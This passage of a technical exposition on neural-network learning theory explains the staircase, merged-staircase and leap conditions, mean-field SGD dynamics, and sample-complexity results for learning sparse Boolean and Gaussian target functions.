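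This network also fails to learn some targets that lack the property. On majority, no neuron keeps a pair such as x₁x₂, because its coefficient is zero, so a network whose neurons receive at most two signals each never learns x₁x₂x₃. But this is a limit of one architecture. For sparse targets, the lower bound that Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved in 2022 for networks of any depth depends on the leap. Majority has leap 1, so the bound gives no reason to think that majority is hard for other networks.

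The largest gap concerns the number of samples. For a staircase whose length grows with d, any polynomial bound is a great improvement over trying all products. But for a sparse target, with a fixed number P of relevant bits, trying all sets of P bits already takes polynomial time, roughly d^P. A theorem that guarantees a polynomial bound without giving the exponent of d therefore can't show that the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is easier to learn than x₁x₂x₃ alone. The dependence on P matters too, and Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that only networks with more than two layers can keep it polynomial.

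### Staircases without their lower steps

Abbe and colleagues also proposed a test of how much regular networks lose compared with SQ algorithms. Take the full staircase and remove all the terms with fewer than j bits:

S_{j→d}(x) = x₁⋯x_j + x₁⋯x_{j+1} + … + x₁⋯x_d,

where the learner does not know the order of the bits. An SQ algorithm can learn this target from the top down. The last term is the product of all d bits, which is the same for every order. The term before it leaves out one bit, so the algorithm tests d products to find out which one, then d − 1 products for the next term, and so on. With d = 30 and j = 15, this takes at most 345 correlations. A network that builds up its products from short ones has to begin with x₁⋯x₁₅, which is one of 155,117,520 products of 15 bits.

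The paper conjectured that regular networks trained by gradient descent cannot learn these targets efficiently when both j and d − j grow with d. If j stayed constant, the shortest term would have constant degree, and a network could find it in polynomial time and use it to learn the higher-degree terms. If the conjecture holds, regular networks are strictly weaker than SQ algorithms, while specially built networks can match them. In the conference talk *Learning sparse Boolean functions*, Abbé (2022) reported a separation of the same kind for very wide two-layer networks, based on joint work with Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz.

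A later result complicates the conjecture for truncated staircases. Abbe and Boix-Adserà showed that a two-layer network can efficiently learn the product of all d bits if each initial weight is randomly set to 0 with a certain probability and otherwise to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every truncated staircase contains this product, so such a network can do better than always predicting zero. For d = 30 and j = 15, however, learning this one term lowers the average squared error only from 16 to 15.

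To refute the conjecture, a network would then have to learn the other terms from the top down. A squaring neuron could in principle take such a step, because multiplying x₁⋯x₃₀ by x₃₀ gives x₁⋯x₂₉. Abbe and Boix-Adserà's result does not show whether gradient descent would find these steps.

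## Which functions can a two-layer network learn from a number of samples proportional to the dimension?

The first staircase theorem does not determine the exponent of d in the number of samples. In a 2022 paper, Abbe and colleagues asked which sparse targets an ordinary two-layer network can learn from a number of samples proportional to d. They found a condition on the monomials that every such target must satisfy, and proved that almost every target that satisfies it can be learned with that many samples.

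### What the definition requires

The definition of learnability with O(d) samples adds a limit on the number of samples to the 2022 definition of success. For every error ε, there must be a constant C, which may depend on h and ε but not on d, such that SGD succeeds whenever d and N are at least C and the number of samples n is at least C·d.

The definition also restricts the training. First-layer weights start at random values of size about 1/√d, the activation function and its first three derivatives are bounded, and a batch contains at most d examples. The step size η times the number of steps can't exceed a constant T, the total training time. Each step uses a new batch of b examples, so training for the full time T takes n = Tb/η samples.

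The number of samples is proportional to d because of noise in the gradient. A gradient averaged over b examples has a random error of about 1/√b in each of the d coordinates of a neuron's weight vector, so one step adds noise of length η√(d/b). Over T/η steps these errors partly cancel and add up to about √(Tηd/b). To keep this total small, η has to be a small multiple of b/d, which makes the number of samples, Tb/η, a large multiple of Td. With d = 10,000 and b = 100, for instance, η must be well below 0.01.

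The paper also covers a second version of the definition, in which the network takes a constant number of large steps, each on a batch of size proportional to d. The main results hold in both versions.

### The merged-staircase property

A target has the merged-staircase property if its monomials can be put in an order S₁, S₂, …, S_m such that each one contains at most one bit that appears in none of the earlier ones:

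|Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)| ≤ 1 for every i.

A simple procedure checks whether a target has this property. It starts with an empty set of known bits, then repeatedly picks an unused monomial with at most one unknown bit and adds that bit, if there is one, to the set. It stops when no unused monomial qualifies, and the target has the property if every monomial has been used. The order of the choices doesn't matter, because the set of known bits only grows, so a monomial that qualifies once will always qualify.

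| Target | Merged-staircase property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₄ | Yes | The monomials add z₁, z₂, z₃ and z₄ in turn |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | Yes | The product adds no new bit after the four single bits |
| z₁z₂z₃ | No | It adds three bits at once |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ | No | z₃z₄ adds two bits |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | No | After z₁, every remaining monomial adds at least two bits |

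The first two targets do not have the original staircase property. In the first, z₂z₃ would have to extend z₂ or z₃, and neither is a monomial of the target. The merged-staircase property allows z₂ to come from z₁z₂, because only the union of the earlier monomials matters. The non-constant targets with this property are exactly those with leap 1.

The newer class of hierarchical staircase functions from *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* contains every merged staircase on P bits, but their local degree can be as large as P. The two notions differ when P grows with d. A target made of P single bits and their product is a merged staircase for every P, but it has no intermediate monomials that would let a network build the product by multiplying a few terms at a time.

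### A training process without d

Abbe and colleagues studied SGD in this setting by replacing it, in two stages, with a process that does not depend on the dimension d.

The first stage uses the mean-field limit, which other theorists had developed a few years earlier. The network's output is an average over its neurons, so it depends only on the fraction of neurons that have each combination of weights. As N grows, these fractions approach a probability distribution over the d + 1 weights of a single neuron. With small steps, this distribution changes smoothly over time. Each neuron follows the gradient of the average loss over all inputs, and neurons influence one another only through the network's output.

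The second stage removes the irrelevant bits. The input consists of relevant bits z and irrelevant bits r, and a neuron's weights split the same way into u and v, so its weighted sum is ⟨u, z⟩ + ⟨v, r⟩. The initial weight distribution is symmetric around zero, so reversing the sign of any one entry of v leaves the distribution unchanged. Training preserves this symmetry, so the output of an infinitely wide network never depends on r.

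The irrelevant bits still affect each neuron. But ⟨v, r⟩ is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it behaves like sG, where s is the length of v and G is a standard Gaussian variable. A neuron now has only P + 2 parameters: its second-layer weight a, the P weights in u, and s. As d goes to infinity, the starting values of u, which are of size 1/√d, go to zero, while s starts at a constant. Let g(z) be the part of the target that the network has not yet learned. With equal, constant step sizes for both layers and no penalty on the weights, the parameters change at the rates

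da/dt = E[g(z) σ(⟨u, z⟩ + sG)],

du/dt = a · E[g(z) σ′(⟨u, z⟩ + sG) z],

ds/dt = a · E[g(z) σ′(⟨u, z⟩ + sG) G].

Abbe and colleagues call this the dimension-free dynamics. For a target that depends on four bits, these dynamics describe each neuron with six parameters, regardless of the input dimension.

One theorem bounds the difference between the real network's output and that of the flow up to time T. The bound is a sum of three terms, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with a power of T:

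- √((P + log d)/d), for treating the irrelevant bits as Gaussian noise and starting u at zero;
- √(log N / N), for replacing N neurons with a distribution;
- √(η(d + log N)/b), for replacing SGD with a smooth flow along the average gradient.

All three terms go to zero if d and N grow and η is small compared with b/d. The exponential factor stays constant because T does. So **a target is learnable with O(d) samples if and only if the flow, started from u = 0, can reach an error below any ε > 0**. The step-size schedule, the penalty and the starting distribution of a may depend on ε. This reduces the question about SGD in d dimensions to one about a flow in a fixed number of dimensions.

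Abbe and colleagues tested the approximation in a simulation in 2022. They used a network with d = N = 100, a sigmoid activation shifted by 0.5, and the target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. They trained both layers together on batches of 150 fresh examples with a step size of ½, and averaged over ten runs. At these sizes the three terms of the bound are about 0.29, 0.21 and 0.59, so even without the exponential factor the bound allows an error of more than half the typical size of the target, which is 2. The actual agreement was much better, with the network's test error and Fourier coefficients staying close to those of the flow until training converged. Both learned the four monomials one after another, in order of degree, and the flow reached a global minimum of the error.

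### Why other targets fail

The flow starts with u = 0, and on some targets part of u can never leave zero. To see when this happens, set s = 0 and write m_k for the k-th derivative of σ at zero. When u is small, a monomial χ_S in the target changes the weight of one of its own bits i at a rate of about

a · (coefficient of χ_S) · m_|S| · (product of the weights u_j on the other bits of S).

A single-bit term in the target immediately moves the weight on that bit away from zero, but a longer monomial can do this for one of its bits only if the weights on all its other bits are already nonzero.

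Take h = z₁ + z₁z₂z₃. The first term changes u₁ at the rate a·m₁, so u₁ grows immediately. The target treats z₂ and z₃ alike and both weights start at zero, so u₂ and u₃ always have the same value, which we can call v. The term z₁z₂z₃ changes u₂ at a rate of about a·m₃·u₁u₃. The term z₁ contributes about a·m₃·u₁u₂. Together,

dv/dt ≈ 2a·m₃·u₁·v.

The rate of change of v is proportional to v, and v starts at zero, so it stays there. This also holds without the approximation. If u₂ = u₃ = 0, neither σ′ nor the network's output depends on z₂ or z₃, and every term in the rate of change of u₂ still contains a factor of z₂ or z₃, which averages to zero.

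The network therefore never learns anything about z₂ and z₃. Its coefficient on z₁z₂z₃ stays at zero, and its squared error can't fall below 1, compared with 2 for always predicting zero. Adding the term z₁z₂ to the target moves u₂ at the rate a·m₂·u₁. This rate has no factor of u₂, so u₂ becomes nonzero as soon as u₁ does.

The general proof starts by running the checking procedure described above until it stops. If the target lacks the property, some monomials remain, and each contains at least two unknown bits. Let M be the largest absolute value among a neuron's weights on the unknown bits. Abbe and colleagues show that M grows at a rate of at most K(1 + t)²·M, where K is a constant. Since M starts at zero, it stays at zero. The network's coefficients on the remaining monomials also stay at zero, so its error is at least the sum of the squares of the target's coefficients on those monomials.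 This holds for every choice of step sizes, penalty, activation function and starting distribution that the definition allows.

In a real network with finite d, the weights start at about 1/√d rather than exactly zero, so SGD eventually escapes, but only after a number of samples that grows faster than d. The condition also applies beyond two-layer networks in the mean-field limit. Abbe and Boix-Adserà used the G-alignment to prove a lower bound, which shows that the condition is necessary for noisy gradient descent whenever training treats all input bits alike.

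### Symmetric targets that also fail

The converse is false: some targets have the merged-staircase property and are still not learnable with O(d) samples. The paper's example is

h = z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄.

Swapping both z₁ with z₂ and z₃ with z₄ leaves h unchanged. The weights of each neuron start at zero and follow equations with the same symmetry, so u₁ = u₂ and u₃ = u₄ at all times. Every neuron, and hence the network's output, depends on the input only through the sums z₁ + z₂ and z₃ + z₄, so the output has the same coefficient c on each of the four products z₁z₃, z₁z₄, z₂z₃ and z₂z₄. In the target these coefficients are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The squared error from these four terms is 2(1 − c)² + 2c², which is smallest at c = ½, where it equals 1. Always predicting zero gives a total error of 4, so the network can learn only part of this target.

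This failure is different from the earlier one. All four weights leave zero, but they cannot become different from one another.

Symmetry does not always prevent learning. The target z₁ + z₂ is symmetric and learnable, because a network with u₁ = u₂ can represent it. A harder case is z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃, which stays the same when its bits are reordered. With X = z₁ + z₂ + z₃, the target equals (X³ − X)/6, so neurons with three equal weights can represent it exactly. But in the 2022 simulation, the flow got stuck at a positive error. When the researchers changed the coefficients of the single bits from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.99 and 1.01, the flow learned the target. They did not determine whether another activation function or starting distribution would make the symmetric version learnable. Majority of three has the same symmetry, so their theorems don't settle whether it is learnable with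 O(d) samples.

The activation function matters too. Hajjar and Chizat proved in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks* (2022) that infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks without biases preserve a broad class of symmetries of the target during training. They also showed that if the target is odd, meaning that it changes sign when all inputs do, the network behaves like a linear predictor throughout training. This is because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so the odd part of the network's output is always linear. Majority is odd, so such a network can learn the linear part ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) but never the term −½z₁z₂z₃.

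A similar obstacle exists for Gaussian inputs. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time (2023)* considers targets that are sums of r neurons with equal weights, identical except for their directions. The first gradient step learns the average of these directions. The network can then learn a second direction only if the target correlates with it once the first is known. That correlation is zero for every direction perpendicular to the average, because the target depends on all r directions equally. A staircase in this setting needs a target that depends on its directions unequally.

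### Why almost all the others succeed

To prove that a target is learnable, Abbe and colleagues had to show that gradient flow reaches an error close to zero. Gradient flows in the mean-field limit can get stuck, and the general convergence theorems rely on assumptions that are hard to check. They avoided these problems by training one layer at a time. The first-layer weights all start at zero, and the second-layer weights start uniformly at random between −1 and 1. They train only the first layer for a short time t, then only the second.

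The second phase is a kernel method, but its features now come from a first layer that has already adapted to the target. Only the P relevant bits matter, so there are 2^P possible inputs. The kernel matrix K has one row and one column for each, with entries

K(z, z′) = E_a[σ(⟨u(a), z⟩) σ(⟨u(a), z′⟩)],

where u(a) denotes the first-layer weights of a neuron whose second-layer weight started at a. During the second phase, the error shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of K. If that eigenvalue is positive, the error falls below any ε in a time that does not depend on d. If it is zero, there is some function of z that the second layer cannot produce, however long it trains. So the proof only has to show that the smallest eigenvalue is positive after the first phase.

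For the plain staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, the calculation is short. Suppose that the derivatives m₁, m₂ and m₃ all equal 1. Integrating the rates from the previous section gives, for small t,

u₁ ≈ at, u₂ ≈ (at)²/2, u₃ ≈ (at)⁴/8.

The exponents double because each new weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of all the earlier ones. A neuron's coefficient on a monomial is roughly proportional to the product of its weights on the bits in that monomial, so each monomial comes with its own power of a:

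| Monomial | 1 | z₁ | z₂ | z₁z₂ | z₃ | z₁z₃ | z₂z₃ | z₁z₂z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The exponents are the numbers from 0 to 7, written in binary with one digit for each bit. The functions 1, a, a², …, a⁷ are linearly independent, so no monomial's coefficient, as a function of a, is a linear combination of the others. The second layer can therefore weight the neurons to isolate any monomial, and the smallest eigenvalue is positive. This argument covers plain staircases of any fixed length with any non-zero coefficients, but it requires a smooth activation function whose value and first P derivatives at zero are all non-zero.

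The eigenvalue may be positive but tiny. In the example, the kernel matrix entry for z₁z₂z₃ is about (t⁷/16)²/15, and the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed it. At t = ½ this is about 1.6 · 10⁻⁸, so the second phase would last many millions of time units. This length does not depend on d, as the definition requires, but it shows how large the theorem's constants can be.

For a general merged staircase, powers of a are not enough to tell the monomials apart. In αz₁ + βz₂, both weights grow in proportion to a and differ only in the coefficient, α or β. The proof therefore keeps the target's coefficients as variables. Abbe and colleagues use the version of the definition with a few large steps, and an activation function that is a polynomial on the range of inputs it receives. P steps on the first layer are enough, since each step can give a non-zero weight to any bit that appears in a monomial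 whose other bits already have non-zero weights. Afterwards, every first-layer weight is close to an explicit polynomial in a and the coefficients.

The outputs of 2^P neurons with different values of a, on all 2^P inputs, form a square matrix. If its determinant is non-zero for some choice of these values, the kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue. The determinant is a polynomial in these values, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. It is therefore enough to show that it is not zero everywhere. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether a polynomial is zero everywhere "polynomial identity testing".

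To do this, Abbe and colleagues looked at the lowest power of a in each weight. Its coefficient is a product of target coefficients, and this product is different for each bit, so different inputs z and z′ give different polynomials ⟨u(a), z⟩ and ⟨u(a), z′⟩. The activation function (1 + x)^L adds 1 to each polynomial and raises the result to the power L. By a theorem that Newman and Slater published in 1979, large enough powers of polynomials are linearly independent if no two of the polynomials are constant multiples of each other. The determinant is therefore not identically zero.

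The resulting theorem applies to any fixed set of monomials with the merged-staircase property. The coefficients for which learning with O(d) samples fails have volume zero in the space of all coefficients, so a target with coefficients drawn from a Gaussian distribution is learnable with probability 1. For αz₁ + βz₂ + γz₁z₃ + δz₂z₄, the failures include every case with α = β and γ = δ, which form a two-dimensional plane in the four-dimensional space of coefficients.

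A result for "almost all" functions can still exclude many that people use, because people rarely choose functions at random and often give them equal coefficients. Abbe and colleagues note that symmetric targets arise naturally in applications, and they did not show that these are the only failures. A target close to a failure still meets the definition of learnable, but the constant can be very large, because the smallest eigenvalue shrinks to zero as the coefficients approach the bad set.

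Another limitation is the activation function, a polynomial of degree L = 2^(8P), which is 16,777,216 for three relevant bits. The theorem also holds for almost every other polynomial of that degree. The researchers proved a similar result for other smooth activation functions, but they had to add a small random polynomial to the activation function between the two phases. None of these proofs covers training both layers at once. The 2022 paper has only simulations of that case. In one of them, the flow learned z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ with an ordinary shifted sigmoid.

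### The gap from linear methods

For a fixed number of relevant bits, a linear method needs on the order of d^D examples to learn a target of degree D, while the network can learn almost every merged staircase from a number of examples proportional to d.

The gap is wider if the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁⋯z_P gets longer as d grows. The standard lower bounds for linear methods don't apply here, because they require the possible targets to be nearly uncorrelated or hard for SQ algorithms, and staircases are neither. Abbe and colleagues got around this by ignoring the low-degree terms, as in the earlier count for the four-term staircase.

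If P = 10 and a linear method has reduced the average error to one fifth of the target's variance, the method has captured 0.8 of the variance. Each term carries a tenth of the variance, so the first three account for at most 0.3. At least 0.5 must come from terms of degree four or more, and the dimension count applies to these terms alone.

In general, reducing the error to a fraction 1 − δ of the variance requires

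min(n, q) ≥ (δ/2) · C(d, ⌊δP/2⌋),

where q is the number of features. With δ = 1/√P, the degree in the binomial coefficient is about √P/2. If P grows without limit, so does this degree, and the number of examples exceeds every fixed power of d. This holds even though the linear method only has to do slightly better than always predicting zero.

The number of samples the network needs stays polynomial in d if P grows slowly enough. For example, if P = log log d, the factor e^(e^P) in the bound equals d, so the bound is of order d² for fixed ε.

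This growth is so slow that d would have to be about 10⁶⁴ for log log d to reach 5, so the superpolynomial gap, as proved, does not apply to inputs of realistic size. The researchers state that a factor exponential in P, rather than doubly exponential, is enough if the target also contains each relevant bit as a separate term. P could then grow in proportion to log d, which is about 14 for an input of a million bits.

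## How long does a network take to find each relevant coordinate?

In 2022 Abbe and colleagues showed that a target without the merged-staircase property takes more than O(d) samples. They could not show how many more, because they used a gradient flow that stays close to SGD only while the number of samples is proportional to d. In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), they followed SGD step by step and found that the training time depends on the target's leap.

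### Computing the leap

In symbols, if S₁, …, S_m are the sets of bits in the target's non-constant monomials, the leap is

Leap(h) = min over all orderings of max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|.

The leap can be computed without trying every ordering. The procedure that checks for the merged-staircase property does this if it always takes the unused monomial with the fewest unknown bits, however many those are. The leap is then the largest number of bits it adds in one step. This works because, at every step, the first unused monomial in an optimal ordering has at most Leap(h) unknown bits, since the monomials before it have all been used and their bits are known. The procedure therefore never adds more than Leap(h) bits at once.

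The table gives the leap of four targets, where k is at least 2. The last two columns show how the number of samples needed grows with d for online SGD (according to the 2023 paper) and for linear methods.

| Target | Bits added in turn | Leap | Online SGD | Linear methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three: ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂z₃) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | d, up to log factors | d³ |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁⋯z₂ₖ | 1, 1, …, 1 | 1 | d | d^(2k) |
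| z₁⋯zₖ + z₁⋯z₂ₖ | k, k | k | d^(k−1), or d log² d if k = 2 | d^(2k) |
| z₁⋯z₂ₖ | 2k | 2k | d^(2k−1) | d^(2k) |

With k = 3 and d = 100, and ignoring constants, SGD needs about 10¹⁰ samples to learn the product of six bits. If the target also contains the product of the first three bits, SGD needs about 10⁴, and for the full staircase it needs about 100. A linear method needs about 10¹² in all three cases. On a single monomial, the network therefore needs fewer samples than a kernel method by only one factor of d.

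The definition also covers Gaussian inputs, for which the terms of the target are products of Hermite polynomials. The first three are He₁(t) = t, He₂(t) = t² − 1 and He₃(t) = t³ − 3t. Each new coordinate then counts as many times as the degree of its polynomial. The function He₃(z₁) depends on only one coordinate but has leap 3, the same as z₁z₂z₃. The target He₂(z₁) + He₂(z₂) + He₃(z₁)He₈(z₂) has leap 2, because its last term adds no new coordinate.

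### Why finding k bits at once takes about d^(k−1) steps

Take the target z₁⋯zₖ and follow a single neuron early in training, when the network's output is still close to zero. Suppose that the weights on the k relevant bits have the same value u, which starts at d^(−1/2). A monomial changes the weight on one of its bits at a rate proportional to the product of the weights on its other bits, so

du/dt = c · u^(k−1).

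Here t is the step size times the number of steps, and c is a constant that contains the neuron's second-layer weight and an average of the k-th derivative of the activation function. With d = 100 and k = 4, the weights start at 0.1 and grow at a rate of 0.001c.

For k ≥ 3 the solution is

u(t)^(−(k−2)) = d^((k−2)/2) − (k−2)ct.

The weight reaches constant size when the right-hand side has fallen to a constant, which takes a time of about d^((k−2)/2) / ((k−2)c). The weight stays small for almost all of this time. With d = 10,000 and k = 4, it starts at 0.01, reaches 0.02 after 75% of the time and 0.1 after 99%, and grows to constant size in the last 1%. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

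The number of steps depends on the step size η, and noise limits how large η can be. Online SGD uses one example at a time, so each step adds a random error of about η to every weight. These errors partly cancel, and after T steps they add up to about η√T. If this is larger than the starting value d^(−1/2), the noise hides the slow growth of the relevant weights. SGD therefore has to meet two conditions:

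- The total training time must be long enough for the weights to escape: ηT ≈ d^((k−2)/2).
- The noise must stay below the starting weights: η√T ≲ d^(−1/2).

Together they require a step size of about d^(−k/2), and the number of steps is

T ≈ d^((k−2)/2) · d^(k/2) = d^(k−1).

When k = 1, the weight grows at a constant rate, so it reaches constant size in constant time. As in the 2022 analysis, the total noise on the irrelevant weights then limits the step size to about 1/d, so SGD needs about d steps. When k = 2, the growth rate is proportional to the weight u, so u grows exponentially and reaches constant size in time about log d. The step size must then be about 1/(d log d), and SGD needs about d log² d steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, SGD therefore needs about as many steps to find two bits at once as to find one.

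| Bits found at once | Time to escape | Step size | Online SGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 1/d | d |
| 2 | log d | 1/(d log d) | d log² d |
| 3 | d^(1/2) | d^(−3/2) | d² |
| 4 | d | d^(−2) | d³ |
| k ≥ 3 | d^((k−2)/2) | d^(−k/2) | d^(k−1) |

The irrelevant weights hardly change during this process. The average gradient on such a weight v is proportional to u^k · v, which at the start is d times smaller than the gradient on a relevant weight. Dividing the relative growth rate of v by the growth rate of u shows that ln v increases by only about u²/2 times a constant. If that constant is 1 and u grows from 0.01 to 0.2, the irrelevant weights change by about 2%.

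The calculation applies to about half of the neurons. The gradient makes the relevant weights larger only if the second-layer weight, the derivative of the activation function and the signs of the k starting weights have a positive product. In the other neurons, it pushes the relevant weights towards zero. A network with many neurons almost always contains some whose relevant weights grow.

When the target contains several monomials, the learning time depends on the leap rather than the degree. Suppose SGD has already found z₁, …, z₄ and the target also contains z₁⋯z₆. The four known bits have weights of constant size, so they contribute only a constant factor to the gradient on z₅ and z₆. The remaining two weights then follow the equation for k = 2, and SGD finds z₅ and z₆ in about d log² d steps instead of d⁵.

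### A run with four plateaus

Abbe and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a target of 14 relevant bits among d = 100,

z₁ + z₁⋯z₅ + z₁⋯z₉ + z₁⋯z₁₄.

They jointly trained both layers of a two-layer network with 300 neurons, using a shifted sigmoid activation, online SGD and a constant step size of 0.4/d = 0.004. The loss fell in four drops separated by plateaus.

| Coordinates found | Monomial that leads to them | New bits | Steps, in powers of d | Steps for d = 100 |
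|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | z₁ | 1 | d | 100 |
| z₂ to z₅ | z₁⋯z₅ | 4 | d³ | 1 million |
| z₆ to z₉ | z₁⋯z₉ | 4 | d³ | 1 million |
| z₁₀ to z₁₄ | z₁⋯z₁₄ | 5 | d⁴ | 100 million |

Always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 4, of which each monomial contributes 1. A coordinate's learning time is the number of steps until the first-layer weights on it reach constant size. For z₁₄, this is the total length of all four plateaus, and the last one is about 98% of it. If the target were only z₁⋯z₁₄, the formula would give d¹³ = 10²⁶ steps.

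The sizes of the gradients determine the order in which the network finds the coordinates. After the first drop, the weight on z₁ has constant size and all the others are still about 0.1. The monomial z₁⋯z₅ has four unknown bits, so it changes each of their weights at a rate of about 0.1³ = 10⁻³. The monomial z₁⋯z₉ has eight unknown bits, so its rate is about 0.1⁷ = 10⁻⁷. This second monomial matters only after the network has found z₂ to z₅, when its rate rises to about 10⁻³ times the product of the five known weights. That product does not depend on d, but it can be small. For example, it is about 0.03 if each weight is 0.5.

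On each plateau the network is close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. Theorists call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. One run cannot establish an exponent, because at d = 100 a constant factor of 100 is the same as an extra factor of d. But the paper also trained a five-layer residual network on z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁⋯z₆, which has leap 3, for d = 50, 100, 200 and 400. The plateaus became more pronounced as d grew, as the theory predicts. With Gaussian inputs and d = 500, the same kind of network got stuck on a plateau when the target was He₃(z₁), but not when it was He₁(z₁) + He₃(z₁), which has leap 1.

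### The information exponent

The method of separating a steady drift from accumulated noise comes from *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020), which studied the simpler problem of finding a single unknown direction with online SGD. In one of its examples, the label is f(⟨v, x⟩), where x is Gaussian, v is an unknown vector of length 1 and f is a known function. The model is a single neuron with the same f, and each step rescales its weight vector to length 1.

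In this problem the average loss depends only on the correlation m between the neuron's weight vector and v. It equals

2 Σⱼ cⱼ² (1 − mʲ) + constant,

where cⱼ is the j-th Hermite coefficient of f. A random starting vector has a correlation of about 1/√d, so only the lowest power of m matters at first. Its exponent k is the information exponent. Near m = 0 the slope of the loss is proportional to m^(k−1), which leads to the same growth equation as before. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that SGD needs more than about d samples for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3, and that these amounts are enough up to further logarithmic factors.

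Training can be divided into a search phase, in which the correlation grows to constant size, and a descent phase, in which it approaches 1. The descent phase takes only O(d) samples for every k, so when k is at least 2, the search uses nearly all the data. One experiment with d = 3000 and f(t) = t³ − 3t used 90 million samples. Starting the same problem from a correlation of 0.5, SGD converged rapidly in runs of 1.5 million samples.

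A small change to f can change its information exponent. For example, t³ = He₃(t) + 3t has a linear part, so its exponent is 1. Subtracting 3t leaves He₃(t), which has exponent 3, and raises the number of samples needed from about d to about d².

For targets that depend on one direction, the leap equals the information exponent, because the network has no other direction to find. With several relevant coordinates, the two can differ. The target of the four-plateau run contains the term z₁, so its information exponent is 1, which describes only the first plateau of about d steps. The leap takes every plateau into account, and the longest one determines the total number of steps.

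A lower bound based on the information exponent k has the same limitation. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved that unmodified online SGD needs at least about d^max(k−1, 1) samples to do noticeably better than a trivial predictor, for a broad set of networks that includes deep ones. For Gaussian inputs, the target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 3 but k = 1, so the bound is only about d. It is this low because the network can reduce the error by learning z₁ alone.

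### The conjecture and its exceptions

Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that the leap determines the training time in general. Their conjecture concerns targets with a fixed number P of relevant coordinates, inputs that are uniform bits or Gaussian, and fully connected networks of polynomial size. The initial weights have a rotationally invariant distribution, and training uses online SGD on the square loss. For any fixed set of monomials and almost every choice of their coefficients, the network reaches an error of ε if and only if the number of steps is at least about

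d^max(Leap−1, 1),

up to logarithmic factors and a polynomial in 1/ε. Each step takes about d operations per neuron, so a network of fixed size needs a total time of about **d^max(Leap, 2)**. This is d² for leaps of 1 and 2, d³ for a leap of 3, and so on. For uniform bits and leaps of at least 2, the exponent matches the lower bound that the same paper proves for CSQ algorithms.

The assumption about the initial weights has to apply to more than the first layer. Otherwise a designer could use the later layers to run another algorithm, as in the networks that Abbe and Sandon constructed. The authors expect the same exponents for other architectures and initial weights, as long as these rule out such constructions. If P grows with d, fitting the target may also be hard, even after the network has found all the relevant bits.

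The words "almost every" exclude symmetric targets such as z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃, for which the three relevant weights are still equal after O(d) steps. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that SGD needs about d steps, times a power of log d, to learn such a target. As a remedy, they suggested giving each input coordinate its own random learning rate.

For Gaussian inputs the exceptions have a simpler explanation. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ has leap 1. Now rotate the axes by setting u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The same target becomes

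√2 · u₁ + ½(u₁² − u₂²).

The function contains u₂ only as a square, so its leap in these coordinates is 2. Rotation does not change the Gaussian input distribution or the distribution of the initial weights, so the training time cannot depend on the choice of axes. Abbe and colleagues therefore proposed using the largest leap over all rotations. *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input* (2024) proves that if this largest leap is at least 2, O(d) samples are not enough in the mean-field regime.

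Rotated leaps of this kind occur in very simple targets. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies the sum of two ReLU neurons that point in different directions. One useful coordinate, z₁, runs along the line halfway between them, and the other, z₂, separates them. Swapping the two neurons leaves the target unchanged but reverses the sign of z₂, so the target depends on z₂ only through even terms. The leap is 1 for z₁ and 2 for z₂, so training has two stages, and the network learns z₁ first.

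### What the proofs cover

Abbe and colleagues proved part of the conjecture, for Gaussian inputs, two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD. Their first theorem covers a single term of total degree D ≥ 2, such as z₁⋯z_D or He_D(z₁). First-layer weights start at ±1/√d, and second-layer weights start at ±κ, where κ is so small that the network's output is close to zero. The neurons then do not affect one another, so the proof can treat each separately.

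When both layers train together, the network fits the target soon after it finds the relevant coordinates, so the error shrinks and the weights stop moving. If the second layer stays frozen, the error never shrinks and the first-layer weights keep growing. Each neuron's weights also start growing quickly at a different, random time, between about d^(D−1) divided by a power of log d and d^(D−1) multiplied by a power of log d. The algorithm therefore stops every large weight at a fixed size Δ and keeps the norm of the small ones at 1. Because this rule treats each coordinate separately, the proof requires the target to depend on individual coordinates instead of arbitrary directions.

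The relevant weights of every neuron with suitable starting signs come close to ±Δ after about d^(D−1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. If training stops earlier by a factor of a sufficiently large power of log d, all weights are still close to where they started. Abbe and colleagues showed that, for narrow networks, even the best possible second layer then has an error of at least 1 − (log d)/d^D, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The network therefore makes almost no usable progress until shortly before the end of the plateau.

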